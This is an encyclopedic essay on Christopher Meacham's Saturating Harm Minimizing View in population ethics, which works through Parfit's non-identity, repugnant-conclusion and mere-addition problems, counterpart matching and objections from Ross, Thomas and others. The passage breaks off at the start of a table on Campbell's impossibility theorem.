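# Christopher Meacham's harm-minimising view in population ethics

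## The problems Meacham set out to solve and the rival answers

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with people whose existence depends on our choices. In 2012 the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a rule for such choices, the Saturating Harm Minimizing View, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. An act is permissible under this rule when no alternative does less harm, and a person is harmed when her life is worse than the best life that she, or someone matched with her in another outcome, could have had. Philosophers still discuss the view partly because it may meet four requirements that Derek Parfit set out in 1984 and could not meet himself. They also discuss it because of its drawbacks. In some choices it forbids creating people who would have good lives, and critics argue that it can even make extinction a duty.

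### Well-being and the procreation asymmetry

Meacham's rule needs a number for how well each life goes. He uses well-being to mean how good a life is as a whole, so a wretched year in a happy life lowers the number without making it negative. He sets zero at the point where a life stops being worth living, so a life at +5 is worth living and one at −5 is not. The numbers add, so ten lives at +10 come to 100. For simplicity, he also assumes that there are finitely many people and options, and that every act has one definite outcome, which the agent knows.

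A person who never exists has no life to assess, so each theory needs a rule on whether to count her welfare as zero anyway. Meacham counts it as zero when he works out how well off someone could have been.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, was more cautious about measurement, assuming only rough comparisons between lives. He introduced the procreation asymmetry through two cases. In one, a woman knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that gives him a few years of life, in pain that no one can fully relieve, and it would clearly be wrong to conceive him. In the other, a couple could have a child whose life would be well worth living. They would love the child, the child's existence would be no worse for anyone else, and their own reasons for and against are evenly balanced. Many people think this couple has no moral reason to have the child.

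The asymmetry is the general claim that we ought not to create people with bad lives but, other things equal, need not create people with good ones. Many people find each half obvious on its own, but the combination needs explaining, because if the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, one would expect the happiness in another to count in favour. Some writers soften the contrast by granting that the couple would do something morally better by having the child, though they have no duty to. Parfit called the asymmetry "alleged" and treated explaining it as a further aim for those who accept it, not as one of his four demands.

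### Parfit's four demands

Parfit was looking for an account of beneficence that he called Theory X. It had to solve the non-identity problem and the mere-addition paradox without leading to what he called the repugnant conclusion or the absurd conclusion. Meacham starts from Parfit's statement that he "failed to find a theory that can meet these four requirements." Others have since argued that nobody will find one. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, and hold that Parfit's life's work contains all the parts such a theory needs.

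**The non-identity problem.** A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, the child gets a bad start, and his life is hard, though worth living. Most people think she should have waited, and the natural reason is that waiting would have been better for her child. In the chapter *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit explains why that reason fails. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Likewise, if the girl had waited, she would have had a different child, and the boy she did have would never have existed. In Meacham's figures, the mother's well-being is 10 either way, the child she has now is at 5, and the child she could have had later would be at 10. Nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet the decision still seems wrong.

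The same problem arises for whole societies. Suppose a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves its successors much worse off for many centuries after that. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy was worse for none of them. Parfit thought the objection to it was just as strong. He could cover both cases with the principle that it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived, but that principle applies only when the same number of people would live in either outcome.

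The **repugnant conclusion** is that ten billion people with a very high quality of life would be a worse population, other things equal, than some much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations only by total well-being has to accept it. In Meacham's smaller example, the choice is between ten people with well-being of 100 each and some number of people with well-being of 1 each. The second group has the higher total once it exceeds a thousand people. Parfit compared this to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

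Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is about which outcome is better, but Meacham recasts it as a claim about what we may or must do. In the strong version, we must bring about a huge population with lives barely worth living instead of a smaller one with very good lives. In the weak version, we are merely permitted to do so. Meacham thinks most people want to avoid both.

Parfit encountered the **absurd conclusion** while trying to avoid the repugnant conclusion. He considered capping the good that extra happy lives can add within any one period, but not the bad that extra miserable lives can add. Suppose an enormous number of people will live in the future, nearly all with excellent lives, but one in every ten billion has a painful disease and a life not worth living. If ten billion of them live in each century, the good in each century far outweighs the one bad life. If they all live in the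 same century, on many Earth-like planets, the good reaches its cap while the bad keeps growing. On this view, the first history is very good and the second very bad, though the lives in them are the same in number and quality. Parfit found this difference impossible to believe. Meacham uses a simpler test, in which a number of people with equal well-being live either all at once or one after another. A theory fails if it permits only one of the two.

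**The mere-addition paradox.** Meacham's figures give three outcomes, to which Parfit's letters can be attached:

- A: ten people at 10.
- A+: ten people at 10 and ten more at 5.
- B: twenty people at 9.

A+ seems no worse than A. The extra people have lives worth living and affect no one else. Parfit imagined a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, so neither group knows that the other exists, and there is no injustice between them. A+ has lower average wellbeing, but Parfit denied that this matters; if it did, whether you should have a child would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

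B, in turn, seems better than A+. According to the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), this is because a population like B has higher average and total welfare and is more equal. Here the average rises from 7.5 to 9 and the total from 150 to 180. It follows that B is better than A. Yet most people think A is at least as good as B, and if they instead accept that B is better, further steps of the same kind lead to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better still.

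### The total view and its person-affecting rivals

Much of the disagreement about how to answer Parfit appears in a simple case. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley reduces the non-identity problem to a choice between creating Healthy, whose well-being would be 100, and creating a different person, Unhealthy, whose well-being would be 1. The table shows what the total view, narrow person-affecting views and wide ones require in that case and in two variations on it. In the last row, the verdict for wide views is that of Meacham's version.

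| Choice | Total view | Narrow views | Wide views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy at 100, or Unhealthy at 1 | Create Healthy | Either is permissible | Create Healthy |
| Healthy at 100, or no one | Create Healthy | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
| Healthy at 100, or 101 other people at 1 | Create the 101 | Either is permissible | Create Healthy |

On the total view, we ought to bring about the greatest sum of well-being. Its holders think that more good lives means more good. Whatever makes an existing life worth having, such as love, knowledge or enjoyment, would be in a new life too, and they see no reason to count it for less because the person's existence depends on our choice. The view also needs no extra principle to handle the case of the fourteen-year-old girl. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, adding up the good in lives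 is a straightforward way to capture Parfit's belief that the change of identity makes no difference. The sum doesn't depend on when people live, so the view avoids the absurd conclusion.

The remaining problem is the repugnant conclusion, which some defenders think they can accept. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues for this in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*. People who find the conclusion repugnant usually picture long, drab lives of bad music and boring food. But a life can also be barely worth living because it is very good but lasts only one second, or because its ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies, and Greaves doubts that all of these are equally repugnant. She adds that people easily forget that such a life is, by definition, a good thing to have.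 Her main argument rests on "impossibility theorems", which prove that no theory can satisfy every condition in certain sets of attractive conditions. Everyone must therefore give something up, and she would rather give up the resistance to the repugnant conclusion than any of the other conditions.

As Thornley observes, the total view can require existing people with wonderful lives to burden themselves until their lives are barely worth living, if that brings enough extra people into being. This is harder to accept than the version in which a deity chooses between two imaginary populations, because here actual people are made worse off.

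Person-affecting views avoid that demand. On these views, how much a person's well-being counts depends on whether that person, or a counterpart, also exists in the other available outcomes or exists already. Jan Narveson summed up the underlying attitude in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Defenders often support this attitude with two claims. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if the person had never existed, there would have been no one for whom that was worse. Defenders add that the total view treats people as containers for something else that matters. Parfit quotes a writer who openly treated them this way, likening sentient beings to boilers to be chosen for their efficiency.

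Narrow views compare a person only with that same person in other outcomes. Healthy and Unhealthy are different people, so neither has a complaint if you create the other, and you may create either. Philosophers long took this verdict to be the most serious objection to person-affecting views, but a growing number now accept it. The views Thornley classifies as narrow include those that Roberts defended in 2011, Mogensen and McDermott in 2019, and Horton, Podgorski and Spencer in 2021. Defenders argue that Unhealthy has a life worth living, could not have had a better one, and has lost nothing. This argument is hard to fault on its own terms. A defender can add that our first reaction to the case of the fourteen-year-old girl comes from imagining one child with two possible childhoods, and that we should give up that reaction once we see that the children would be different people.

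How far one can follow them probably depends on the resources case. It is easier to accept that the girl did nothing wrong than that the well-being of people who suffer centuries of avoidable hardship gives us no reason to choose another policy. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes the general problem as one of containment, because a theory that starts out neutral about creating happy people tends to become neutral about too much, including the choice between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

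Wide views are meant to keep Narveson's attitude while avoiding the verdict on Unhealthy. They match people by identity first, then match some who are not identical. Healthy and Unhealthy become counterparts, so Unhealthy falls 99 short of what her counterpart would have had, and you must create Healthy. When the choice is between creating someone and creating no one, you still need not create anyone. Wide views are attractive because they restore the explanation people give unprompted, that having the child now is worse for the child. Meacham argues against Parfit that if strict identity were what mattered in such judgments, it would be puzzling that nearly everyone ignores it at first.

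The obvious objection is that a view which matches strangers is no longer about what is good or bad for particular people. Thornley notes that the view requires creating Healthy here although doing so is better for no one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a better outcome must be better for somebody. Meacham anticipates the related worry that his view is merely "person-affecting-ish", and calls it not unreasonable. He replies that a view which solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

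(Parfit used the words "narrow" and "wide" too, but for something else. His wide principles count being created with a good life as a benefit and compare the benefits that different outcomes give to whoever exists in them. The usage here is Thornley's, which he takes from later work by Thomas.)

### Forerunners and reception

Little in Meacham's rule for measuring harm was new. Narveson had argued since 1967 that morality concerns the happiness of people and gives us no duty to produce more of them. According to Thornley, a view McDermott constructed in 1982 already requires us to minimise harm, preserves the asymmetry, and compares people by strict identity. Meacham's paper does not cite it. He does cite Melinda Roberts's *Child versus Childmaker* (1998), and describes his rule as a quantitative version of her view, with almost the same prescriptions. Wrigley had already used counterparts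 in 2006 to address the non-identity problem in genetic selection. Meacham's contribution was to combine a harm-minimising rule with a matching that pairs as many people as possible, and to test the combination against all four of Parfit's demands.

Greaves gave the result its best-known praise. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, recorded when she directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, she calls it "the best theory that I've seen in person-affecting spirit". But she says she is not quite sure what to make of the theory overall, and her own favourite is the total view. She also recalls Meacham ending his paper by admitting that he was not really convinced and claimed only to have found the best person-affecting theory there is. Her account is a little stronger than what he wrote, which was a footnote saying that he is sympathetic to defences of utilitarianism and that something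 like it "may well be correct".

Greaves holds that the impossibility theorems apply to Meacham's theory as much as to any other, so it too must have some unwelcome consequence. Meacham thinks they do not apply to his theory, because they assume that outcomes have a ranking that stays the same whatever other options were available, and he denies that any such ranking settles what we ought to do.

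## How the view measures harm and matches people across outcomes

Meacham's proposal combines a rule about harm with a method for pairing people in different outcomes. When the same people will exist whatever the agent does, the method can pair each person with herself, and the harm rule alone determines the verdict.

### The Harm Minimizing View

Consider every outcome that an agent could bring about at a given moment. A person's peak well-being is the highest level she has in any of them. An outcome harms her by the amount by which her well-being there falls below her peak, and the harm of the whole outcome is the sum of these shortfalls:

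The harm of an outcome W is the sum, over every person who exists in W, of that person's peak well-being minus their well-being in W.

The Harm Minimizing View (HMV) permits an option if and only if no other option does less harm. "Harm" here has only the meaning that the view's formula gives it. Someone with a superb life counts as harmed if another available outcome would have made her life slightly better, whether or not anyone injured her.

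Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, will exist either way. In the first outcome, both have wellbeing 10. In the second, Ann has 15 and Bob has 0. Ann's peak is 15 and Bob's is 10, so the first outcome does 5 units of harm and the second does 10, and the agent must choose the first. The total view agrees, since total wellbeing is 20 in the first outcome and 15 in the second. When the same people exist in every outcome, the sum of their peaks is fixed, so the outcome with the least harm also has the greatest total. The two views can disagree only when the choice affects who exists.

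Meacham counts non-existence as 0 when working out a person's peak, but sums harms only over people who exist. This produces both halves of the procreation asymmetry. If a person with a good life exists in only one outcome, her peak is in that outcome, so creating her does no harm. Not creating her adds no harm either, because the sum then excludes her. If her life would instead be bad, her peak is 0, so creating her does harm equal to the amount by which her welfare falls below 0.

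Meacham's example is the Question of Creation. An agent can create no one or create two people, one at +5 and one at −5. The happy person's peak is 5 and the unhappy person's is 0. Creating no one does no harm, and creating both does 0 + 5 = 5 units of harm, so the view requires the agent to create no one. Raising the happy life from +5 to +500 makes no difference, because that person's peak rises with it. Some critics, including Sikora and Holtug, think this is wrong. They would permit either option in the original case and would require creating both people if the lives were at +6 and −5. Meacham does not share these intuitions, though he says his own are not very strong.

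Thomas sketches a less strict view that also accepts the asymmetry, which he calls regret minimisation. On this view, an outcome is regrettable to the extent that the people in it, taken together, would have done better in some other outcome. Two people with welfare levels of +6 and −5 gain 1 overall from existing, so there is nothing to regret and the agent may create them or not. The HMV forbids creating them because it counts each person's shortfall separately and does not offset one person's loss with another's gain from existing.

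The stipulation about zero can seem arbitrary, because an absent person has a level of 0 when we ask how well off someone could have been but no level when we ask who has lost out. John Broome and Gustaf Arrhenius have argued that approaches of this kind are incoherent, and Meacham relies on other philosophers' replies to them. Thomas offers a rationale that seems to answer at least the charge of arbitrariness. Someone with a bad life exists to suffer from it, but if a person who would have had a good life never exists, no one has a claim to the well-being she would have had.

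### Counterparts and context

The HMV alone does not solve the non-identity problem. Each of the fourteen-year-old girl's possible children exists in only one outcome, so his welfare there is the highest he has in any outcome, and neither option does any harm. To solve the problem, the HMV needs a basis for treating the later child's life as one that the earlier child could have had.

Meacham bases this matching on counterpart theory, David Lewis's account of what it means to say that things could have gone differently for someone. On this account, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible world contains a plumber who resembles Bob closely enough in the relevant respects to be his counterpart. Lewis thought that the relevant respects vary with the conversation. If a friend tells the girl that her child will be better off if she waits, the remark creates a context in which the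 two children are counterparts. If a philosopher then insists that nobody could have had different origins, that creates a context in which they are not, so both the friend and the philosopher speak truly.

Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, counts this flexibility among the theory's attractions, because our judgments about what could have happened to a person do shift in this way. But it is awkward in ethics, because whether the girl acted wrongly would depend on how people were talking about her. Meacham wants one answer, so for moral purposes he gives up Lewis's shifting relation and looks for a stable one.

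Meacham judges candidate ways of matching people by whether they stay the same across contexts, whether they fit our intuitive sense of who is who, and whether they give plausible verdicts when combined with the correct moral theory. He admits that the last test is delicate, since we are trying to work out the correct moral theory at the same time, so he assesses the rule and the matching as a pair. This is reasonable, but it means much of the case for the matching has to come from the verdicts it leads to.

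### The four conditions

Meacham calls his matching a saturating counterpart relation. It takes the people in one available outcome and assigns them counterparts in another, subject to four conditions:

1. **One-to-one.** Nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. **Match before the choice.** Anyone who exists before the moment of choice has as her counterpart someone exactly like her in every respect up to that moment. In ordinary cases this is simply herself.
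3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. **Minimisation.** No other matching that meets the first three conditions would give the outcome under assessment less harm.

The Saturating Harm Minimizing View, or SHMV, is the HMV applied with a matching that meets all four conditions. Several matchings may do so, for instance when two future people have the same well-being and could trade places. They all give the same verdicts, and Meacham says this is the main reason for including the fourth condition.

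The harm of an outcome is the sum of the harms to each person in it. The harm to a person is the highest well-being that she or any of her counterparts in the other outcomes has, minus her well-being in the outcome being assessed. If she has no counterpart in another outcome, her well-being there counts as 0. The calculation is repeated for each outcome, with a separate matching of people for each ordered pair of outcomes.

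In the case Meacham calls the Somewhat-Happy Addition, the agent can create one person, a, at 10, or two people, b at 10 and c at 5. None of them exists yet. When we assess the second outcome, saturation requires either b or c to have a as a counterpart:

| Who has a as a counterpart | Peak of b | Peak of c | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Minimisation selects the first row, so creating two people does no harm. Creating a alone also does no harm, because her peak is 10 whether her counterpart is b or c. Both options are therefore permissible.

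The example also shows why the direction of the matching matters, since c may be a's counterpart without a being c's. Identity doesn't allow this, because if a is the same person as c, then c is the same person as a. Counterpart theorists had accepted one-way matches long before Meacham, because the person in another world who most resembles you may resemble someone else in your world even more.

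Now suppose that c already exists. The agent can leave her at 10, or lower her to 5 and create a new person at 10. The well-being levels are the same as before, but the second condition now pairs c with herself. Minimisation applies only after that condition, so it cannot change the pairing. Lowering c would leave her 5 below the level she could have had, so the agent must leave her at 10.

Thornley describes wide views as pairing people by identity first, but Meacham's second condition does this only for people who exist before the choice. Suppose a girl named Clara will be born next year whatever we do. She could have a life at welfare level 10, or a life at 5 with a brother at 10. Meacham's conditions allow the brother to be matched with Clara in the outcome where she has the better life, and then nobody is worse off than their counterpart. Most of us would say that Clara has lost something,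 though a counterpart theorist might reply that no further fact settles whether the two Claras are the same person. Meacham allows that extra conditions, applied before minimisation, could bring the matching closer to our intuitive identifications. He claims only that his four conditions would agree with the best version in most cases.

### Three of Parfit's problems

In the case of the **fourteen-year-old girl**, the girl exists before the choice, so she is her own counterpart. That leaves one child in each outcome, and saturation makes them counterparts. The child she would have now has a welfare of 5, while his counterpart would have 10 if she waited, so having him now does 5 units of harm. Waiting does no harm, so the view requires her to wait.

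Some philosophers would explain the intuition without matching people across outcomes. They take "it will be worse for her child" to be about whoever turns out to be her child, much as "the president is getting older" can be about whoever holds the office. Meacham thinks Parfit's wording suggests a particular child, since Parfit writes that waiting would give "him" a better start. But Meacham adds that the SHMV gives the right verdict on either reading.

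For the **repugnant conclusion**, the choice is between ten people at 100 and a much larger number at 1. The HMV alone permits both, because the two populations have no members in common, so everyone is at her peak and neither option harms anyone. It therefore avoids the strong version of the conclusion, which requires the larger population, but not the weak version, which only permits it. Once saturation applies, ten members of the larger population have counterparts at 100. Each of them falls 99 short, for a total harm of 990. The others are at their peak of 1 and add no harm, so the total stays at 990 however large the population is. Choosing the smaller population harms no one, so the agent must choose it.

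The **absurd conclusion** is simpler to handle. In Meacham's test, equally well-off people live either all at once or one after another. None of them exists before the choice, so the second condition does not apply. Saturation gives every person a counterpart at the same level in the other outcome, so nobody is worse off than their counterpart and both options are permissible.

### Is minimisation ad hoc?

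Critics suspect that Meacham added the fourth condition to get the verdicts he wanted. Without it, the Somewhat-Happy Addition would have no settled answer, because pairing c with a would make the second outcome harmful.

The best defence of minimisation is that it is a generalised form of symmetry. If we replace everyone in a population with different people at the same levels of well-being, the result should be morally equivalent to the original. Minimisation ensures this by matching each original person with a replacement at the same level. If we then lower one person's well-being, the loss under the matching is exactly the size of that reduction.

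For two populations of equal size, the defence is sound. The gap between two paired lives is twice the higher level minus the sum of both. The sum of all the levels is fixed, so the matching with the smallest sum of higher levels also has the smallest total gap. A matching therefore minimises harm exactly when it pairs lives as closely as possible.

The choice of counterparts can change the verdict when the populations differ in size. Suppose the girl could have a child now at welfare level 5, or wait and have twins at 10 and 5. The child needs only one counterpart, and minimising harm pairs him with the twin at 5. He then has no shortfall, so having him now is permissible. It would have been wrong if waiting had produced only the happier twin. Minimising harm does not always pair people whose welfare levels are closest. If the child were at 9 and the twins at 10 and 1, he would be paired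 with the twin at 1. An extra condition matching first-born with first-born would make having him now wrong again, but only if the first-born twin were the happier one.

In a theory he calls complex necessitarianism, Thomas averages over all the matchings that meet two conditions, rather than choosing one. Everyone who exists in both outcomes, including future people, must be her own counterpart, and as many of the others as possible must be paired. When the people created have positive well-being overall, the value of an outcome is the total well-being of those who have counterparts, averaged over these matchings. In the case of the twins, leaving aside the mother, who is at 10 either way, having the child now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7.5, the average of the twins' well-being. Waiting is therefore better, as most people would expect.

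But averaging does worse on the Somewhat-Happy Addition. If nobody in one outcome is identical to anyone in the other, creating one person at 10 is worth 10, while creating two people at 10 and 5 is worth only 7.5. Averaging therefore makes it wrong to create the pair, though both would have good lives and nobody would be worse off. Thomas himself calls the theory "a bit too ad hoc to be satisfactory". Minimisation allows creating the pair, but it also gives the unwelcome verdict about the twins.

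### Why should a stranger's life count as one's own loss?

Saturation faces the deeper complaint already noted against wide views: a life that falls short of a stranger's is not thereby worse for anyone.

Saul Kripke raised a similar worry about counterpart theory itself. Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election, may care very much that he might have won, but Kripke thought Humphrey would not care at all whether someone else, however similar, won in another possible world. Sider replies that a correct analysis need not be obvious. Humphrey can care about something under the description "I might have won" without caring about it under the description "I have a counterpart who wins", even if the two amount to the same thing. The reason to accept that they do is that counterpart theory fits how we talk about possibility and avoids several paradoxes.

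This reply works better for Lewis than for Meacham, because Lewis's counterparts resemble each other, whereas a person with welfare 1 in a vast population may have nothing in common with her counterpart at 100. Meacham suggests that our moral judgments are comparative, so we pair people up even after being told that they are different people. That is plausible for the girl's two possible children, who would fill the same place in her life, but less so for two universes of strangers. Meacham says that little depends on this explanation.

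Meacham also offers a fallback for people who want to keep Lewis's relation for ordinary talk about what could have happened. They can have the moral rule use a separate relation, "counterpart*", which follows the four conditions. It would match the ordinary relation in most everyday contexts but differ in others. The verdicts stay the same, but Meacham acknowledges that the claim that waiting would be better for the girl's child then needs some hedging. People who reject counterpart theory entirely can still use the procedure as a bare algorithm. He concedes that this makes it less well motivated, and leaves others to decide whether the results make up for this. The counterpart* version seems to me to have much the same weakness, because it no longer rests on any claim about what the people concerned could have had.

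Another response would be to match only people who already exist. Meacham objected to this in a later online discussion. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a child with a great life, or have that same child with a life barely worth living, all without making anyone else worse off. If future people have no counterparts, all three options are permissible, even the last, and he finds this hard to reconcile with the thinking behind person-affecting views. He is surely right. But the example shows only that a future child should be her own counterpart, which narrow views already accept, and doesn't support matching her with a different person.

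### Ten people at 100, or a trillion at 99

Saturation also decides cases in which nobody's life is near zero. Suppose an agent can create ten people at 100 or a trillion people at 99. Ten of the trillion have counterparts at 100 and are 1 unit worse off than them, so creating the larger population does 10 units of harm and creating the smaller does none. The SHMV forbids creating the larger population, even if it had a trillion times as many people. Critics object that this is the wrong way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because people found it repugnant to give up wonderful lives for a vast number of poor ones, and here every life is wonderful.

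Meacham does not answer this objection, which is not among the five he discusses at the end of his paper. He accepts a milder verdict of the same kind in discussing the mere-addition paradox, where his view requires choosing ten people at welfare level 10 over twenty at level 9. He counts this in the view's favour.

A defender could say that we have no reason to create happy people, so the extra lives at 99 don't count in favour of creating the trillion, and only the small loss remains. That explains why creating the trillion is not a duty, but not why it is wrong. The prohibition depends on treating ten of the trillion as having lost something. A narrow view, on which no one loses anything, would permit either population.

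The verdict that the agent may not create a trillion people at 99 instead of ten at 100 looks stranger when compared with a similar choice. When all the possible people are in the future and have good lives, minimising harm means matching the people in the smaller population with the best-off people in the larger one. So if the agent can create either ten people at 100 or ten people at 100 plus a trillion at 1, nobody falls short in the larger population, and she may create it even though the trillion additional lives are barely worth living.

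Thomas's regret minimisation permits choosing either ten people at welfare 100 or a trillion at 99. It also permits choosing a large enough population at 1 over the ten at 100. This is the weak repugnant conclusion, which Meacham introduced saturation to avoid.

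## Why adding an option can make a good life wrong to create

Suppose an agent can create either no one or a girl with welfare +5. On Meacham's view neither option harms anyone, so both are permissible. Now suppose the agent could also create the same girl at +10. Creating her at +5 would then harm her by leaving her 5 below the highest welfare she could have had, so it becomes wrong, while creating no one is still permissible. Her life at +5 is now an improvable life, one that would have been better under another available option.

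This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the principle that how two options compare does not depend on which other options are available. Meacham restates it in terms of permissibility. If two options are both permissible in some choice, then in every choice that includes them, either both are permissible or neither is. If only one of them is permissible in some choice, the other is wrong in every choice that includes both. In the example, creating no one and creating the girl at +5 are both permissible until the third option becomes available.

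Melinda Roberts has suggested a way to deny that views like Meacham's violate IIA. If a full description of an outcome includes the options the agent had, the same outcome never occurs in two choices with different options, so no theory can violate IIA. Meacham points out that this makes the principle empty. He grants for the sake of argument that his view violates it, and argues that the violation is a strength because it solves the mere-addition paradox.

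### The mere-addition paradox

The three outcomes are A (ten people at welfare level 10), A+ (ten at 10 and ten at 5) and B (twenty at 9), and nobody in them exists before the choice. When B is available, the ten worst-off people in A+ have counterparts at 9, so each falls 4 short. When A or A+ is available, ten of the people in B have counterparts at 10, so each of those ten falls 1 short.

| Available outcomes | Harm of A | Harm of A+ | Harm of B | Permissible |
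|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 0 | 0 | – | Both |
| A+ and B | – | 40 | 10 | B |
| A and B | 0 | – | 10 | A |
| A, A+ and B | 0 | 40 | 10 | A |

The first three verdicts match what most people think about each pair. Together with IIA, they lead to a contradiction when all three outcomes are available. A and A+ are both permissible when they are the only options, so when B is added they must be either both permissible or both wrong. A+ is wrong when B is the alternative, so it is wrong here, and A must be wrong too. B is wrong when A is the alternative, so it is also wrong here, which leaves the agent with no permissible option.

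Some people judge instead that A+ is required over A, or that A and B are both permissible. Meacham proves that every combination of these variants leads to the same contradiction. So anyone who keeps the three judgements and thinks that an agent always has at least one permissible option must reject IIA.

Meacham responds similarly to the principle that adding a happy person to a permissible outcome, while changing nothing else, always produces another permissible outcome. His view satisfies this principle when those two outcomes are the only options and can violate it only when there are more. He therefore thinks the real disagreement is about the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

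The proof does not show that the three judgements are correct or that every violation of IIA is acceptable. The total view satisfies IIA because it rejects the third judgement and favours B over A. In the girl's case, violating IIA seems right, since anyone who creates her should give her the better life. The violation is harder to accept in cases critics have found where the added option does not offer such an improvement to everyone concerned.

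### Asymmetric Creation and Dominant Creation

Meacham discusses one such case himself and credits it to James Patten. In Asymmetric Creation, an agent can create no one, two people at +5 and +10, or two people at +6 and +9. Minimisation makes the people at +5 and +6 counterparts, and likewise the people at +10 and +9. The person at +5 then falls 1 short of her counterpart, and so does the person at +9. Creating either pair does 1 unit of harm and creating no one does none, so the agent must create no one.

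Meacham grants that this may seem "a funny prescription". He thinks it seems so because we rely on IIA without noticing. Each pair would be permissible if the only alternative were creating no one, so we assume that both remain permissible when all three options are available. To show that this reasoning goes wrong, he offers Dominant Creation, a case in which we can create no one, two people at +5 and +10, or two people at +10 and +20. Each pair is again permissible if the only alternative is creating no one. But when all three options are available, creating the worse-off pair does 15 units of harm however we match the people, and it seems wrong.

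The two cases violate IIA in the same way. In Dominant Creation, however, creating the worse-off pair would be wrong even if the only alternative were creating the better-off pair. In Asymmetric Creation, both options are permissible in any choice between two. For example, if the only options are to create one pair or the other, each does 1 unit of harm, so both are permissible.

One can therefore reject IIA because of Dominant Creation and still accept a weaker principle, which Thomas (2019) finds compelling in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. According to this principle, an option that would be permissible in a choice against each alternative alone should also be permissible when all of them are available. Meacham's verdict in Dominant Creation is consistent with this principle, but his verdict in Asymmetric Creation violates it, so his diagnosis doesn't remove the objection.

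A defender can reply that each pair includes someone who could have had more, and that the agent can avoid this by creating no one. Matching people across outcomes also makes the problem rarer. If the third option only swapped the two people's levels, each life would be matched with an equal one, and no one would count as harmed. But any small difference in how the levels are spread brings the problem back. If the agent could create two people at 1,000 and 1,005 or two at 1,001 and 1,004, the view forbids creating either pair.

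### Ross's case

In 2015 Jacob Ross published a case in which the extra option is plainly one that nobody should choose. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, uses these figures:

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Does not exist | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Anne's peak is 10 and Bob's is 1,000. Option 1 does the least harm, so a harm-minimising rule requires it. Saturation does not change the figures, whether or not Anne exists before the choice. Yet Option 1 is worse for Anne than Option 2 and better for no one. The only objection to Option 2 is that Bob could have been at 1,000, which would have required giving Anne a dreadful life. If Bob complained, the agent could reply that the only way to avoid harming him without ruining Anne's life was never to create him. Joe Horton calls this a "backfiring objection".

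Without Option 3, the view requires Option 2, which then does no harm. Adding Option 3, the worst option by the view's own standard, makes Option 2 wrong and Option 1 a duty. Thomas discusses a version of the case with harms of 10, 80 and 220. He calls Option 2 the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for an option that beats each of the others in a two-way choice, and holds that an agent ought to choose such an option whenever there is one. He also reports that Tatjana Višak used the case against Meacham's version of the view in unpublished work.

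Meacham could repeat his warning against reasoning from pairs of options, but it has less force here, because someone who entirely rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can still think it wrong to make Anne worse off in order to avoid creating Bob.

A defender could instead change the procedure by removing the most harmful option, recalculating everyone's peak, and repeating until the remaining options tie. In Ross's case, this removes Option 3 first. Bob's peak then falls to 10, and the procedure selects Option 2. The verdicts on the mere-addition paradox stay the same.

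### Three attempts to keep the asymmetry

Michael McDermott, Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski have each proposed a theory that keeps the procreation asymmetry without requiring Option 1 in Ross's case.

McDermott revised his own harm-minimising view in 2019. Under the new rule, a person can object to an option only if some alternative is better for her and does less total harm. Bob cannot object to Option 2, because the only option that is better for him does more harm. Anne cannot object to Option 1 either, for the same reason, so both options are permissible. Thomas thinks permitting Option 1 is still a mistake, though a smaller one than requiring it.

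Horton's 2021 theory is based on whether anyone can reasonably object to an act. Roughly, a person who did not consent to the act can reasonably object if there was an alternative that meets three conditions. It would have been better for her, it would have given more total well-being both to the people who now exist and to those who would have existed instead, and no one could reasonably have objected to it. In Ross's case, only Option 2 is free of reasonable objections.

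Podgorski's 2023 theory compares options in pairs, as in a tournament. People who are worse off under one option than under the other have complaints against it. People who have good lives under that option, and would not exist under the other, provide answers that offset those complaints. An option defeats another if it faces weaker unanswered complaints, and makes the other wrong if it also defeats everything the other defeats. In Ross's case, Option 2 defeats both rivals and is the only permissible choice.

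Thornley shows in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that these theories have problems of their own. Suppose we can create Amy alone at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Horton's theory permits creating Amy at 1 but forbids creating both at 49. Amy can't cite the option of both at 49 when she objects to being at 1, because Bobby can object to being at 49.

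The case against Podgorski's theory starts with a choice between Amy alone at welfare 100 and a pair with Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. His theory forbids creating the pair, but permits it if the agent could also create Bobby alone at 1. The SHMV does better in both cases, since it requires creating Amy at 100 if neither person exists yet.

### Campbell's impossibility theorem

Campbell argues that no theory of this kind can escape trouble. His main example is the Sadistic Dominance Case, shown here with the harm that the SHMV assigns to each option:

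| Option | Ella | Fred | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | Does not exist | 10 |
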